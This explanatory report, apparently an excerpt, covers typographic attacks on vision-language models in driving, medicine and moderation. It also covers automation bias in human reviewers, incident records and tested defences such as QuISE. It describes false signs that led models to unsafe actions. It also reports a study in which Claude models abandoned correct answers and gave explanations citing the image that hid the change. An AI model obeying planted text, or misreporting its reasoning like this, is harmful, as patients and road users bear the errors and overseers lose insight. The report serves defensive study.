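False alarms may be easier for experts to dismiss. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

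### Wrong advice from language models

A chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose, which might make it more persuasive than a system that only displays a category. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust or Verify?* with GPT-4o and 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore the model's suggestions. For one group, the suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases. The control group's suggestions had no errors.

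The doctors who were offered the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the group average. Training did not prevent the harm, but as Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had been trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

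Something similar happened in ordinary practice at 16 clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on patients' records. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. The model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final notes. In another 118 cases, a risk in the clinician's first draft was gone from the final notes, so removing the tool would also have had a downside. The clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, which suggests they did not follow the model automatically.

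### How misleading text changes the reviewer's task

In most of these experiments, people received wrong advice without being told what caused the error. A radiologist whose scan contains text too faint to notice is in a similar position. If the text is clearly visible and obviously false, such as "no bleeding" written across a pool of blood, a reviewer may do better than the doctors in these studies.

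Ordinary text in an image could make the reviewer less accurate. A pathologist who believes an outdated pen label on a slide is unlikely to question a model that has copied it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

The model's explanation may hide the source of the error. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 radiology images, then gave them a false finding as typed text or as the output of a software tool, not as words in the image. When the typed text attributed the false finding to a radiologist, Claude Opus 5 gave up its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases.

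The explanations almost never mentioned that the new answer conflicted with what the model had seen before. Between 67% and 100% of them, depending on the model and the test, cited the image as the reason for the wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm with no sign of overinflated lungs. After the false finding, it described overinflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its curve. A doctor who saw only the second explanation would have no hint that the model had changed its mind. (The study is a small pilot, and another Claude model classified the explanations.)

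With other explanations, a reviewer who had time to read them would have a good chance of catching the mistake. GPT-4o quoted the "PROCEED ONWARD" sign when it directed the robot car to drive at an obstacle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers sometimes included a warning that the text on a surgical video didn't match the picture.

Researchers could measure how often reviewers catch such mistakes by showing doctors the same scans with a model's answers to the clean images, with its answers to images containing false text, or with no answers. They would also need to vary how visible the text was, because the size of the problem probably depends on it.

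### Drivers, remote operators and moderators

Automation bias also occurs outside medicine, and researchers first described it in aviation. But the percentages from mammography can't replace measurements on drivers or moderators, whose work differs in ways that affect all three conditions.

A driver supervising an automated car can usually see the same sign as the camera and has the skill to judge it. The difficulty is noticing the car's mistake, deciding what to do and braking in time after watching an uneventful road.

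A remote operator who advises a robotaxi may have more time if the car has stopped to request help. The operator would probably recognise a cardboard sign as a prank if the video was clear enough. But a car that requests help only when its model has low confidence may not do so when a sign has caused the model to make a confident mistake, and the operator would then have no chance to correct it.

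Moderation has a similar gap. If a platform sends its staff only flagged images, they can approve a family photo wrongly flagged for the caption "gin rummy night", but they never see the beer that the model approved as apple juice. For the images they do see, it matters whether they see the model's label first. A moderator who reads "hateful" before looking at a meme is in much the same position as the radiologists who saw a suggested category, and may have far less time for each image.

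### Review designs that might help

The evidence that explanations help people catch a model's errors is mixed. In the trial with 457 clinicians, explanations based on the image recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a gain that was not statistically significant.

Written explanations did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. A control group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's real answers, including its mistakes. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Those who saw a single diagnosis or a ranked list of five possibilities were not significantly more accurate.

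Radiologists also gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model far more often with the ranked list (63% to 80% of cases) than with step-by-step reasoning (about 30%) or a single diagnosis (25% to 31%). The list seems to have made the wrong answer at the top more convincing, although it was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning arose because the model was right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. If false text has distorted the model's description of a scan, each step may look sound to a doctor who doesn't check it against the image.

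A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases. The model's advice was seriously wrong in three cases. The control group saw only the advice. The second group also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

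The traffic light depends on the other models making different mistakes. This is a serious weakness when text in the image causes the error, because all the models may read the same false words. The two tools in the skin-lesion experiment by Paul and colleagues often did.

People who judge before seeing the AI's answer avoid that problem, because they can't copy their first opinion from the model. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate can't be compared directly with the mammography results, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make the experts give in more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

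The most encouraging result comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for patients with sepsis before seeing an AI's recommendation. They then said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a second opinion, but also 29% of the safe ones.

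All the doctors made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, so the experiment can't show that deciding first protected them. They had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Eye-tracking suggested that they didn't check the patient's chart or monitor again when a recommendation was unsafe. They may have rejected it because it looked absurd, so the result may not apply to a more plausible error, such as "no tumour" on a scan.

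Radiologists who have to record the main findings before opening an AI draft also lose some of the time the draft was supposed to save. They would lose less time if the hospital required this only for a random sample of scans. Most scans would then go without the extra protection, but the hospital would learn how often radiologists reach a different answer when they haven't seen the model's.

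## What incident records show and how to estimate the harm

None of the experiments on misleading text injured anyone, so they can't show how often such text causes harm outside a laboratory. A search of news since June 2026, and of Waymo's recall reports on construction zones, flooded roads and school buses, found no case in which text in an image had misled a vehicle and caused harm. This narrow search did not cover other manufacturers' recalls, US crash reports, the FDA's adverse-event reports on medical devices, the EU's data on content moderation or the public databases of AI incidents, which may contain such cases.

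A wider search might not have turned up much more, because these records are poorly suited to identifying this kind of cause.

### What each record could show

| Record | What gets into it | Where misleading text could appear as a cause | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recall reports | Safety defects, with or without a crash | The maker's account of the defect and its cause | None found (Waymo only) |
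| US crash reports for automated vehicles | Collisions | The written narrative | Not searched |
| FDA adverse-event reports | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving medical devices | The written description of the event | Not searched |
| EU moderation database | Platforms' decisions to remove or restrict content | The platform's stated reasons | Not searched |
| AI incident databases | Mostly cases that reached the news | The summary, if someone had already found the cause | Not searched |

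The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, calls crash reports a primary source of information about potential defects in automated driving. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting rules. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and most lesser crashes go into a monthly report.

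The order defines a crash as a physical impact. If a robotaxi obeys a false sign and drives down a closed road without hitting anything or making anyone else crash, the company has nothing to report. If there is a collision, the company would most naturally mention a misread sign in the report's narrative, but it can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential. NHTSA also warns that in reports under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes confused self-driving systems with driver-assistance systems, so even basic facts in those reports can be unreliable.

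A manufacturer must tell the FDA when its medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. The manufacturer could report that a false label in an image misled the software, but only if somebody noticed the label. A missed tumour may not be discovered until months later, and the hospital may blame the radiologist who signed the report. Errors by general chatbots may never enter this system, since their developers don't sell them as medical devices.

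The EU database has a different limitation. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must submit a statement of its reasons, including whether it used automation. The platform writes this while it still believes the decision is right, so a card-game photo blocked for the caption "gin rummy night" would look like any other removal under a rule against alcohol. The image of beer that a model approved as apple juice would not appear at all, because the platform took no action against it.

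Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover all these sectors but depend mainly on news reports. Their entries can list text in an image as a cause only if a journalist or investigator has already identified it.

To show that words in an image caused an accident, an investigator would need the image the model received and would have to run the same version of the model on it again, with and without the words. Even a good description of the accident would not be enough. The test is impossible if nobody kept the image or if the developer has withdrawn the model.

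### The Waymo recall of June 2026

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 fifth-generation robotaxis that could drive on freeways. Some had driven past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. At first sight this looks like the missing case, in which a car misread a sign and put people in danger.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own account of 13 events on three dates. Six took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. The other seven took place in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

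Waymo left the form's space for describing the cause blank in the first version that NHTSA received, on 17 June, and in the amended version of 2 July.

"Did not recognize" could mean that the software did not pick out the signs, picked them out without reading them, or read them correctly without working out that they applied to the ramp ahead. In all three cases the car gave a true sign too little weight, whereas a typographic error happens when a model gives text too much. A false sign reading "ramp open" in front of a row of barriers would have tested for a typographic error. The recall report never mentions misread words, and nothing in it suggests that any of the signs was false, so the recall is not a known case of a typographic error.

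The remedy doesn't reveal the cause either. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car may be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones more reliably and let remote staff help a car that enters one. These changes would be useful whichever explanation is right. (A car that is quicker to believe it has reached a construction zone may also be easier to stop with a fake closure sign, though ignoring a real one is usually worse.)

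Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more events between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips across the country. It recalled 4,488 vehicles but had not yet found a permanent remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 events (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*), so anyone who looked only at crash reports would miss them.

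Two other Waymo recalls involved defects that could be mistaken for errors in reading signs. In one, Waymo's cars passed US school buses that had extended their folding arms with the word STOP. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had stopped or were stopping, then set off again too soon. In the other, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop.

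Investigators may take much longer to establish the full cause. Waymo finished updating its cars for the school-bus problem in November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later because most of the incidents had occurred after the fix. The inquiry is partly to find out what caused them.

### Why an empty record is weak evidence

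Statisticians have a simple rule for events that nobody has yet seen. Suppose a model meets misleading text n times, each time with the same unknown probability p of a harmful failure. If the occasions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n encounters with misleading signs have all been harmless, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which such a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 harmless encounters, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%.

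The number of trials, n, is hard to find. According to Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, Tesla's head of AI told investors in the summer of 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". If every mile counts as one independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one notable incident per 127,000 miles. That bound depends on what "notable" means, since Tesla had filed 22 incident reports with the regulator, though some may concern cars with a supervisor on board. It also can't be used to estimate the risk from misleading signs, because nobody knows how many the cars passed, if any.

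Total mileage therefore can't serve as n. A company might have completed 10 million trips without a known failure caused by text. If one trip in 100,000 passed a misleading sign, there were 100 encounters and the bound is 3% per encounter. If only one trip in 10 million did, the company has learned almost nothing about how its cars respond, because there was only one encounter.

There is a fair reply to this. A passenger cares about the risk per trip, not per sign, and 10 million trips without harm put that risk below about 3 in 10 million. The reply is correct as long as two things are true. Misleading signs must stay as rare as they were during those trips, which nobody can promise once people learn that a printed sheet can redirect a car. And the company must have noticed every failure. If it recognises only a share d of the failures as caused by text, the bound becomes:

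upper bound = 3 / (d × n)

If 100 encounters produce no recorded failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% when every failure is recognised, but 30% when only one in ten is. If failures caused by text are never recorded as such, a clean record gives no bound. For sources that nobody searched, there is no basis for claiming even a clean record.

### Estimating the harm from its parts

Since the records can't supply a rate of harm, the alternative is to build one from its parts:

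expected harm per use = chance that misleading text is present × added error × chance that nothing else catches the error × severity

Added error is the increase over the baseline error. Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier events having happened, so the third is the chance of missing an error caused by text, which can differ greatly from the chance of missing an ordinary error.

In the following example, every number is invented except the added error of 0.80, the increase in dangerous answers that Burbano and colleagues measured when they showed GPT-4o misleading signs in their driving test. Suppose that one robotaxi trip in 100,000 passes a sign of this kind, and that the car's other systems fail to catch 5% of the resulting errors:

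1/100,000 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 4 in 10 million

In 10 million trips, the cars pass 100 such signs, the model makes 80 extra errors, and the other systems fail to catch 4 of them. If one uncaught error in 20 injures somebody, that is one injury per 50 million trips.

Burbano and colleagues used signs that they knew worked, so 0.80 would be much too high for a sign that misleads by accident.

The calculation also shows that more research would help on the first factor, which is a guess. If the true figure were one trip in 1,000, the result would be a hundred times higher, and if it were one in 10 million, a hundred times lower. Most published experiments measure the added error, which for a vulnerable model has the least room to increase the estimate. The added error can't be greater than 1, so correcting 0.80 could raise the result by no more than a quarter.

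An empty incident record can also help test the estimate. If 4 failures are expected in 10 million trips, the chance of having none is about 2%, so a complete record with no failures would be good evidence that the estimate is too high. But if investigators recognise only one failure in ten as caused by text, the expected number of recognised cases falls to 0.4, and the chance of finding none rises to 67%.

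### A hospital and a platform

The same calculation gives very different results in other settings. The second column below is for a pathology slide that a model reads before a doctor does, and the third is for an image posted on a social network.

| | Robotaxi trip | Pathology slide | Posted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text present | 1 in 100,000 (invented) | 6 in 10,000 (partly invented) | 1 in 1,000 (invented) |
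| Added error | 0.80 (CHAI) | 0.6 (from 2024 tests) | 0.1 (invented) |
| Nothing else catches it | 5% (invented) | 30% (invented) | 90% (invented) |
| Uncaught errors | 4 in 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 100,000 |

For the slides, the first figure comes from the survey of German institutions and an invented assumption that one in 200 readable labels is wrong. The added error is the drop in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy when labels are false, rounded.

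On the road, the estimate depends mainly on how often a car encounters misleading text, which is also the factor a malicious person can change most easily. In the hospital, writing on slides is ordinary, and staff could check a sample to measure how much of it is wrong. It is harder to estimate how many errors the doctor's review would miss. A pathologist who diagnoses from the tissue before seeing the label might miss 5% of these errors, while one who reads the same false label and trusts it might miss nearly all of them. The hospital estimate could therefore be six times lower than the table suggests, or about three times higher.

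For the platform, severity matters most. At the invented rates, 100 million images a day would produce 9,000 uncaught errors. Nearly all might be harmless pictures wrongly removed or mildly rude ones left up. But if one a day were a missed death threat, it would matter more than all the others combined. An average over all 9,000 would hide it, so a platform needs a separate estimate for each serious type of content. It would also have to measure how much error text in images adds, since the available moderation studies don't isolate this.

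### When many copies make the same mistake

All these results are averages, and an average can poorly describe what a fleet of identical cars will do. If the 100 encounters with misleading signs in the robotaxi example involve 100 unrelated signs and the failures are independent, each encounter has a 4% chance of an uncaught error. The company should then expect about 4 errors and has a 98% chance of at least one.

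Now suppose that all 100 encounters involve the same sign, at a busy junction, and that every car runs the same software and responds the same way. There is a 96% chance that no car fails and a 4% chance that all 100 do. The average is still 4 failures, but a company will most likely record none until a single sign causes 100.

This also undermines the 3/n rule. A hundred identical responses to one sign count as one independent trial. With n = 1, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, so a clean record is compatible with almost any failure rate. A company should count how many different misleading signs its cars have passed, and under how many different conditions.

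Real fleets fall between these extremes, because light, traffic and viewing angle differ from car to car. But 12 of the 13 Waymo events in the June recall report happened on two days. The report doesn't establish whether the cars encountered the same closures, and text was not the known cause. It does show that a fleet can go weeks without a listed event, then have five or seven in a day.

Clustering also affects severity. Thirty robotaxis that stop at the same false road-closure sign could block an ambulance, whereas one would be only a nuisance. A hospital group that uses one model at every site could repeat one clinic's labelling mistake for all of that clinic's patients before anyone compared cases.

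The other safeguards can fail together in the same way. The 5% in the robotaxi example might be an average of two situations. An independent brake would catch nearly every error that sends the car towards a pedestrian, but almost none that send it down an empty closed road. If a prankster happened to choose a sign that causes the second kind of error, the brake would fail nearly every time, and the estimate for that sign would be about 20 times too low.

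## Tests of defences and what they cost

A defence can reduce harm by reducing the errors that misleading text causes, or by making it more likely that something else catches them. Most published tests measure the reduction in errors, usually on everyday photographs. They also show that models that are harder to mislead with words are often worse at reading the words they need.

### Changing the question

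The easiest defence is to reword the question, which works even with a closed model. In 2024 *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* tested this on LLaVA 1.5 with 1,570 images covering object recognition, colours, counting and reasoning. With a plain multiple-choice question, false words lowered accuracy by about 42 percentage points. When the researchers asked the model to describe the picture in detail and look for anything it had missed before answering, the drop shrank to 18 points. The description gives the model true statements about the picture to weigh against the false word.

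This approach has worked less reliably on later models. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, tested a prompt of this type on six open models. On multiple-choice questions about objects, when the images contained false words, the prompt raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points for four models and lowered it for the other two. One of those two was the newest model, Qwen3-VL 8B, which fell from 72.4% to 64.0%. Five of the six also became worse at reading text, and answers took twice as long. Step-by-step descriptions also had mixed effects in the surgical tests, helping Qwen 2.5-VL but hurting GPT-o4-mini-high.

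Another defence is to have the model inspect the image for suspicious text or logos before it answers. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found that this corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors that attacks had caused in four models. It also turned 2% to 13% of the answers that had been right despite the attack into wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini's overall accuracy fell slightly.

### Covering the text

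A filter can hide words in an image before it reaches the model. *Devil in the Lens*, which studied wearable devices, proposes blurring only the text that a filter classifies as high-risk, because other text in a street or shop is often useful.

Slightly blurring false text in an image does little to stop it from misleading a model. Lu and colleagues took 600 images with false words added and altered only the area containing the words. Before any alteration, two models averaged 57% accuracy on these images. Changes that kept the wording, such as a mild blur, lower contrast or a different font, raised accuracy to 65%. Deleting the words or replacing them with something harmless raised it to 87%, close to the 89% the models scored on the original photos. A hospital that blurs or fades the text on its scans may therefore get little protection.

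Deleting text from an image removes needed information when the question is about that text. It also works only if software finds the text. In the oncology tests, dark grey text on a black background misled GPT-4o about as often as clear text did. If a filter misses such text, the model can still read it, and staff may wrongly assume that the image is safe.

### Retraining the model

Retraining can teach a model to ignore text, so tests of this defence need to check whether the model can still read. Waseda and colleagues built such a test from ordinary photographs that already contained writing. For each photo, they paired a question they wrote about an object with one about the writing. They also made copies of the photos with a false word added away from the existing text.

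They then retrained six models in two ways, each with 16,000 examples whose images contained false words. "Ignore-text" training used only object questions, while "balanced" training used half object questions and half reading questions. In the table, the object scores are for images with a false word and the reading scores are for images without one.

| Model | Objects: before | Objects: ignore-text | Objects: balanced | Reading: before | Reading: ignore-text | Reading: balanced |
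|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 73.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 49.5 | 30.3 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 68.3 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 54.5 | 15.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.9 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 84.6 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.4 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 59.2 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 81.3 |
| SmolVLM 2B | 51.3 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 72.3 | 35.4 | 68.9 |

Ignore-text training made every model worse at reading, and the 13B LLaVA lost 72% of its reading score. Balanced training gave almost the same protection with little or no loss of reading ability, the best published result for any defence that changes the model. The object scores look too high, though, because a misleading word shouldn't help. After balanced training, Qwen2.5-VL answered 98.0% of the object questions correctly without a false word and 99.2% with the kind of false word that had previously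 misled it most. In these multiple-choice questions, the added word was always one of the wrong options, so a model could learn to rule out whichever option was written on the picture.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also improved on open questions, which offer no options to rule out. But it matters in a pathology laboratory, because most of the writing on slides there is true, and a model that has learned to distrust added labels could do worse than one that copies them.

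Retraining only the language model worked about as well as retraining the whole system, but retraining only the vision encoder did not. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on object questions with false words was 98.5% after retraining only the language model and 62.3% after retraining only the vision encoder, which was lower than before retraining. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that switching off attention heads in vision encoders gained at most 1.7 points.

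CLIP-type models have no language model of this kind to retrain, so they need different defences. Defense-Prefix (2023) puts a learned token before each category name. In tests by Liu and colleagues on three sets of sticky-note photos, it raised the average accuracy of five CLIP models by 8, 13 and 16 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary photos. It works only where someone has listed the categories in advance. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a typed instruction to attend to the text or to the rest of the image, but someone still has to know which the task needs.

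### QuISE, step by step

QuISE, a defence proposed by Lu and colleagues, changes the image rather than the model, so it also works with closed models. It can be used without knowing whether an image contains an attack, such as a note reading "taxi" beside a clock when the model is asked to name the object.

1. The model lists the text it sees, and a separate OCR program locates it. The model then picks out any text that could affect its answer to this question, in this case "taxi".
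2. Software erases that text. The model checks a list of candidate words for two with different meanings that have nothing to do with the question or the picture. Software then makes two copies of the image, with one of these words in each.
3. The model answers the question for both copies. If the answers are valid and match, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the model's answer to the original image.

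If both copies lead to "clock", the false label no longer affects the answer. The matching rule is meant to protect text that the model needs. If the question had been what the note says, the two copies should have led to different answers, and QuISE would have kept "taxi".

The choice of unrelated words comes from an experiment on 1,810 images. Replacement words relevant to the question could still influence the answer, especially if they contradicted the picture. If a word was unrelated to the question, whether it matched the picture made little difference.

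Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 images with false text. The recovery rate is the share of attack-induced errors that it corrected.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

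More than half of these images carry false captions generated with the method that Qraitem and colleagues introduced in 2024. These captions are much more effective at misleading models than an unrelated word on a sticky note. On SCAM's handwritten notes, GPT-4.1-mini scored 99.1% without a defence and 99.7% with one. The improvement a buyer could expect therefore depends heavily on the kind of text in its images.

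All the attack collections are older than QuISE, so nobody designed them to get around it. This is a common weakness in tests of defences. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), which tests several defences against written instructions, acknowledges that its attack images were optimised only against undefended models.

### What the harm rate counts

When attacks are rare, a defence that runs on every image and has a harm rate of about 1% could spoil more answers than it repairs. If one image in 10,000 contained an attack, QuISE would repair, on average, less than one answer per 10,000 images. It would spoil about 50 to 110 if its harm rate on clean images were 0.5% to 1.1%.

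But the harm rate doesn't apply to clean images. Lu and colleagues define it as:

harm rate = right answers under attack that the defence made wrong / all right answers under attack

Every image in this calculation contains false text. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 0.8% is about 32 spoiled answers, compared with a net gain of about 2,670 correct ones.

The researchers tested clean images separately. On photos of aircraft, food and everyday objects, where the question did not require reading, QuISE spoiled none of the right answers among 9,006 predictions by three models. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/9,006, or about 3 in 10,000. A defence that repairs about 0.7 answers per 10,000 images could therefore still do more harm than good. To rule that out, the researchers would need about 43,000 clean predictions without a spoiled answer:

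3/n < 0.7/10,000, so n > 43,000

(The 9,006 predictions cover only about 3,000 different images, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests.)

The measured losses from QuISE are in reading. On two sets of questions about text in clean photos, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80.5% of its usual score when QuISE was used. If 100 of a company's 10,000 images required reading and the model normally got 80 of them right, it would get about 16 fewer right with QuISE. False text would have to mislead the model on about 21 of the 10,000 images before QuISE corrected more answers than it lost.

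Deleting the selected text instead of replacing it gave 0.9 to 2.5 points higher accuracy under attack, but the models kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of their reading scores. With only one edited copy, and so no matching rule, Qwen2.5-VL kept 40.5% of its reading score. Adding a third copy and requiring all three answers to match raised the share kept to 83.2% but slightly lowered the recovery rate.

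The matching rule is likely to be weakest when there are only two possible answers. For example, a small L may be the only sign of which hand an X-ray shows. If software replaces the L with unrelated words, the model may guess "right" for both copies. Because the guesses match, QuISE would throw out the correct answer, "left". The same could happen with "bleeding" or "no bleeding" if the picture is unclear. Lu and colleagues did not test medical images, so a hospital would have to check for this error before using the method.

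QuISE also takes time because, when it finds text to replace, it needs at least six calls to the model to read the text, select the relevant part, check the replacements and answer for three versions of the image. Guo and Su give a range of half a second to two seconds per call for a model in a car, so six calls run one after another would take 3 to 12 seconds. This delay may be acceptable for a radiology report but not for a car approaching a junction.

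### Safeguards in a hospital

A hospital can also change what reaches the model and what happens after it answers. None of the experiments described so far tested these safeguards against misleading text, so the argument for them is based mainly on how they work.

One safeguard is to store annotations separately from the image's pixels. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows software to do this with measurements and comments and display them over the scan. A hospital can then show the doctor both and send the model only the scan. This would keep out a colleague's typed diagnosis, but not pen marks on a glass slide or a lead marker placed in the X-ray beam to show the side of the body, because these are captured in the image itself. The hospital can supply the side as a separate data field, though someone can enter it wrongly.

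For surgical video, encrypting and signing the stream between the camera and the model would make it much harder for an intruder to insert a caption unnoticed. The protection has to start before other software adds overlays, because otherwise a false "no polyp" message from a faulty detection program would reach the model with a valid signature.

Comparing an image with an unmarked original can catch text that someone added later. If the hospital has a trusted copy from the scanner, software can compare the two files and stop when they differ. If the image comes on a disc from an outside clinic, the clinic would have to send a signature or a second copy by another route, because an attacker who altered the only copy would leave nothing to compare it with.

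A laboratory that scanned its slides before anyone wrote on them could run the model on both versions and raise an alert if the answers differed. This is similar to QuISE, except that the laboratory has a real unmarked image and doesn't need to make one. But true labels could cause most of the alerts. If a laboratory had 10,000 slides, 1,200 might have readable writing and, as in the earlier invented example, 6 might have false writing. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 61% of slides without a label and on 100% of those with a true label. True labels would therefore change its answer on about 39% of the slides that had them, causing about 470 alerts, while false labels would cause about 4. Pathologists might soon stop taking the alerts seriously, although a model better at reading tissue would produce far fewer of them.

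### Limits on what a sign can do

Lidar and a brake that the language model can't overrule guard only against collisions. A map can catch some other errors, such as an instruction to turn the wrong way into a one-way street. Maps are least useful for checking temporary notices, which exist because the road has changed. After its construction-zone recall, Waymo's response included identifying planned roadworks better, which would also help a car check whether a closure sign is real.

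Engineers could also adopt a simple rule that written words can make a vehicle more cautious but never less. A sign could then make a car slow down or a drone reject a roof, but it couldn't cancel a stop for a pedestrian or certify a roof as safe. In the experiments by Burbano and colleagues, this rule would have blocked the effect of the "PROCEED ONWARD" sign in front of the robot car and the "Safe to land" sign on the hazardous roof. It would not have helped the drone that mistook a sports car for a police car, because neither answer was more cautious. That drone would need other evidence, such as the patrol car's reported position.

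The rule would make false "road closed" signs more effective. It would also cause trouble when a road worker directs traffic through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road, because the car would not normally do either. The car would have to call a remote operator, which is slow and expensive but probably better than letting anyone with a printed sheet direct it through a red light.

### Separate scores for words and pictures

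A platform can score the picture with its words covered, then the words alone, then the whole post. A photo of beer captioned "apple juice" should get a high score for alcohol in the first check. The skunk meme should pass the first two checks and fail the third, if the model can detect the insult.

The difficulty is deciding what to do when the scores disagree. Blocking a post whenever any score is high would catch the beer and the skunk, but it would also block the card game captioned "gin rummy night" and posts that quote an insult to object to it. It would multiply false alarms too. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and the mistakes are independent, the three together flag:

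1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

If 10,000 posts had the same share of harmful content as the random Bluesky sample, 9,730 would be harmless. One check would wrongly flag about 97 of those, and three checks would wrongly flag about 289. That increase may be acceptable for detecting threats and child abuse, but it is harder to justify for mild nudity.

Severe cases also need human review, as long as the delay doesn't add to the danger. A platform could hide a suspected abuse image immediately and have trained staff look at it before closing the account or contacting the police. Posts whose scores disagree are worth sending to staff, because they can include pictures that the combined check approved. The experiments on reviewers suggest that it also matters whether staff see the model's verdict first.

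### Can text be evidence but never a command?

The main objection to removing or ignoring text is that people need these models to read. A model that ignores text can't read a drug label to a blind person, follow a road worker's sign or recognise a threat written across a photo of a school. Burbano and colleagues consider filtering out text and accepting only authenticated instructions, and conclude that both work only in tightly controlled settings. A car can't learn to recognise every road worker in advance, as a smart speaker can with the members of a household. They argue that a machine must judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings, physical state and task. They suggest several defences but did not test any.

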